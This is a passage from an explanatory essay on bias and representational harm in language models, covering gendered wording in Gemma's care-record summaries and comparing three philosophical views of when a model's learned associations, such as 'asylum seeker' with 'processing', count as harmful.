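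The word "text" was so common because Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where the man's version began "Mr Smith has care needs". Making the document the subject of the sentence instead of the woman is a mild form of depersonalisation, and here it differs by gender even though the records match.

Two of Rickman's measures were of tone, and Gemma's summaries were more negative for men on both. (Rickman rejected a third measure because it gave otherwise identical records different scores by gender.) But councils allocate care according to need, so women could lose out if their summaries play down illness. A researcher who equated negative language with bias would miss this and conclude that Gemma disadvantaged men. Similarly, an association between asylum seekers and danger might count against them, or it might reflect the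 danger they fled, which an asylum claim has to show.

Rickman measured only the models' outputs. The study does not trace Gemma's wording to its training data or internal vectors, or test whether social workers would offer less care after reading the summaries. A later commentary, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, suggests that the bias reflects one model's training choices. This is a reasonable guess because Llama 3 did not show the bias, but Rickman did not test the explanation. The commentary also reports that Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones. In Rickman's word counts, however, BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more for women, and Gemma used more mental health terms for men.

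### Three views of when an association is wrong

Even if a model's internal associations predicted harm perfectly, that would not settle whether an association is objectionable before it affects anyone. Researchers disagree on this, partly because they have different views of what a representational harm is.

On one view, only effects on people count as harm. Chien and Danks (2024) define these effects broadly in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, arguing that a representational harm is a change in someone's beliefs, feelings or other mental states that may later hurt a person. Discrimination and hate crimes can be evidence of such a change, but they are not the harm. For example, a system might label a man a credit risk but still approve his loan. He loses nothing material, but the label may wrongly lead him to think less of himself.

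An advantage of this view is that researchers can look for harm in people. Chien and Danks suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as those on stress or self-esteem, and giving them to people before and after they interact with a system. They acknowledge that linking a lasting effect to a particular conversation could take years of follow-up.

The hardest case for this view is a reader who already shares the prejudice in a model's output. Suppose an immigration officer asks for a summary of some asylum claims, and the model compares the applicants to vermin. The officer has always thought this, decides the claims as he would have anyway, and never shows the summary to anyone. The summary changes nobody's beliefs, treatment or standing, so on this view it does no harm. A defender could reply that the model is dangerous because it might influence other readers. That explains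 why someone should fix the model, but not why this summary already seems wrong.

A second view avoids this problem by holding that a demeaning representation is wrong in itself. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed, separates the words a speaker uses from what the speaker does with them and from what happens as a result. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but the speaker is making a request, and someone may pass the salt as a result.

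Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group as things that a model's output does, and representational harm as the result. Strictly speaking, they too define harm by its effects. But one of those effects is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which in their account happens as soon as the model generates the output, even if no reader changes their mind. The summary about vermin would therefore be harmful even if the prejudiced officer were its only reader.

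Their taxonomy is useful for institutional writing because it covers more than insults, including blaming victims for their circumstances, playing down a group's suffering and dismissing needs that differ from the majority's. An official could do all of these in polite language. But the note "Detainee 4471 was assessed as medium risk" is hard to classify, because it makes no claim about detainees in general and does not insult this one. The closest category is probably treating people as objects, though the note fits it poorly.

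The main objection to the second view is that a model has to represent demeaning ideas in order to recognise them. A hate speech detector needs an internal link between "refugees" and "vermin" to recognise text that calls refugees vermin. If the link were wrong in itself, the detector would be flawed for having a link it needs. One possible reply is that the detector represents the fact that some people call refugees vermin, which is different from representing refugees as vermin. This distinction is fair, but an association test cannot detect it, because both would put the two words close together. The second view therefore works better as a standard for what models write than for what their vectors contain.

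On a third view, an association that matches real rates is knowledge, and it becomes bias only when a model applies it to an individual inappropriately. Hu and colleagues similarly locate bias in how a model uses what it has learned about race. In the surname study, for example, Gemini could link surnames with status without using that link in its scoring.

Chien and Danks accept part of this argument. They suggest that depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may be permissible if it accurately describes the economy. The information could help governments design better policies, and a system without it might approve loans for people who then get no support in repaying them. Applying a group's rate to an individual is also sometimes acceptable. A doctor who knows that a condition is more common in a group may have good reason to check a patient from that group earlier.

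The most serious difficulty for the third view is that accuracy does not settle which facts a model should mention. Suppose a model writes stories about psychiatric wards in which staff restrain patients exactly as often as hospital records show. The rate is correct, and the model has not judged any real patient. But the records contain little about patients' friendships, jobs or jokes, so the stories contain little about them either. Readers who know psychiatric patients only from such stories would get a misleading picture of them, even though the rates are accurate.

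The rates can also be hard to interpret. If a country detains most asylum seekers on arrival, a strong link between "asylum seeker" and "detention" is accurate, but it reflects the government's policy. Calling the link "knowledge" may hide the treatment that produced it, as controlling for register can.

### "Asylum seeker" and "processing"

Suppose a model links "asylum seeker" with "processing" but treats asylum seekers no differently from anyone else. On all three views, this link is not yet a harm, though for different reasons.

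If only effects matter, the answer depends on what "no differently" covers. Chien and Danks would not consider equal decisions enough. A man might ask for help with a letter to his daughter's school and receive a draft that opens with the status of his asylum claim. Nobody has refused him anything, but the model has treated him as an asylum case, and he may well notice. If nothing like this happens either, then on this view the association has done no harm.

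If demeaning representations are wrong in themselves, whether an association counts as bias depends on what the model writes. "The office is processing her claim" is an ordinary description of paperwork. "The centre processes 400 asylum seekers a week" describes people as if they were paperwork. Both sentences place the same words near each other, so a model could learn the same association from either. Measuring the model's internal vectors would not show which sentence it is likely to produce.

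If accurate associations count as knowledge, the link is acceptable, because offices do process asylum claims. A model without it would be worse at explaining the asylum system to the people who have to go through it.

The three views differ if the associated word is "threat" instead. On the first view, the association still does no harm until it affects somebody, although a developer would have good reason to investigate before then. On the second, it becomes wrong when the model expresses it in a demeaning way. On the third, it is an error unless there is evidence that asylum seekers are more dangerous than other people.

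Part of the disagreement is about the word "bias". If it means any systematic skew in how a model represents a group, a strong enough link between the group and "processing" qualifies, whether or not it harms anyone. If it means an unfair skew, the link probably doesn't qualify, especially if the model makes the same link for people applying for planning permission. Researchers could avoid some confusion by reporting the association and the harm separately.

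It is hard to show that a model treats asylum seekers no differently from other groups. Equal results in one task do not guarantee equal results in another, and the mortgage study found that a model whose approvals looked fair still contained information about race that could alter its decisions. The result also depends on which groups are compared. In the surname study, Qwen 3.7 Max showed no meaningful difference between elite and common surnames, but it scored candidates with any kind of surname 2.7 to 5.8 points lower than anonymous ones. Comparing only elite and common surnames would have missed this. Similarly, a model might show no difference between asylum seekers and benefit claimants because it treats both equally unfavourably, so a fair test would also need a group that rarely appears in official files.
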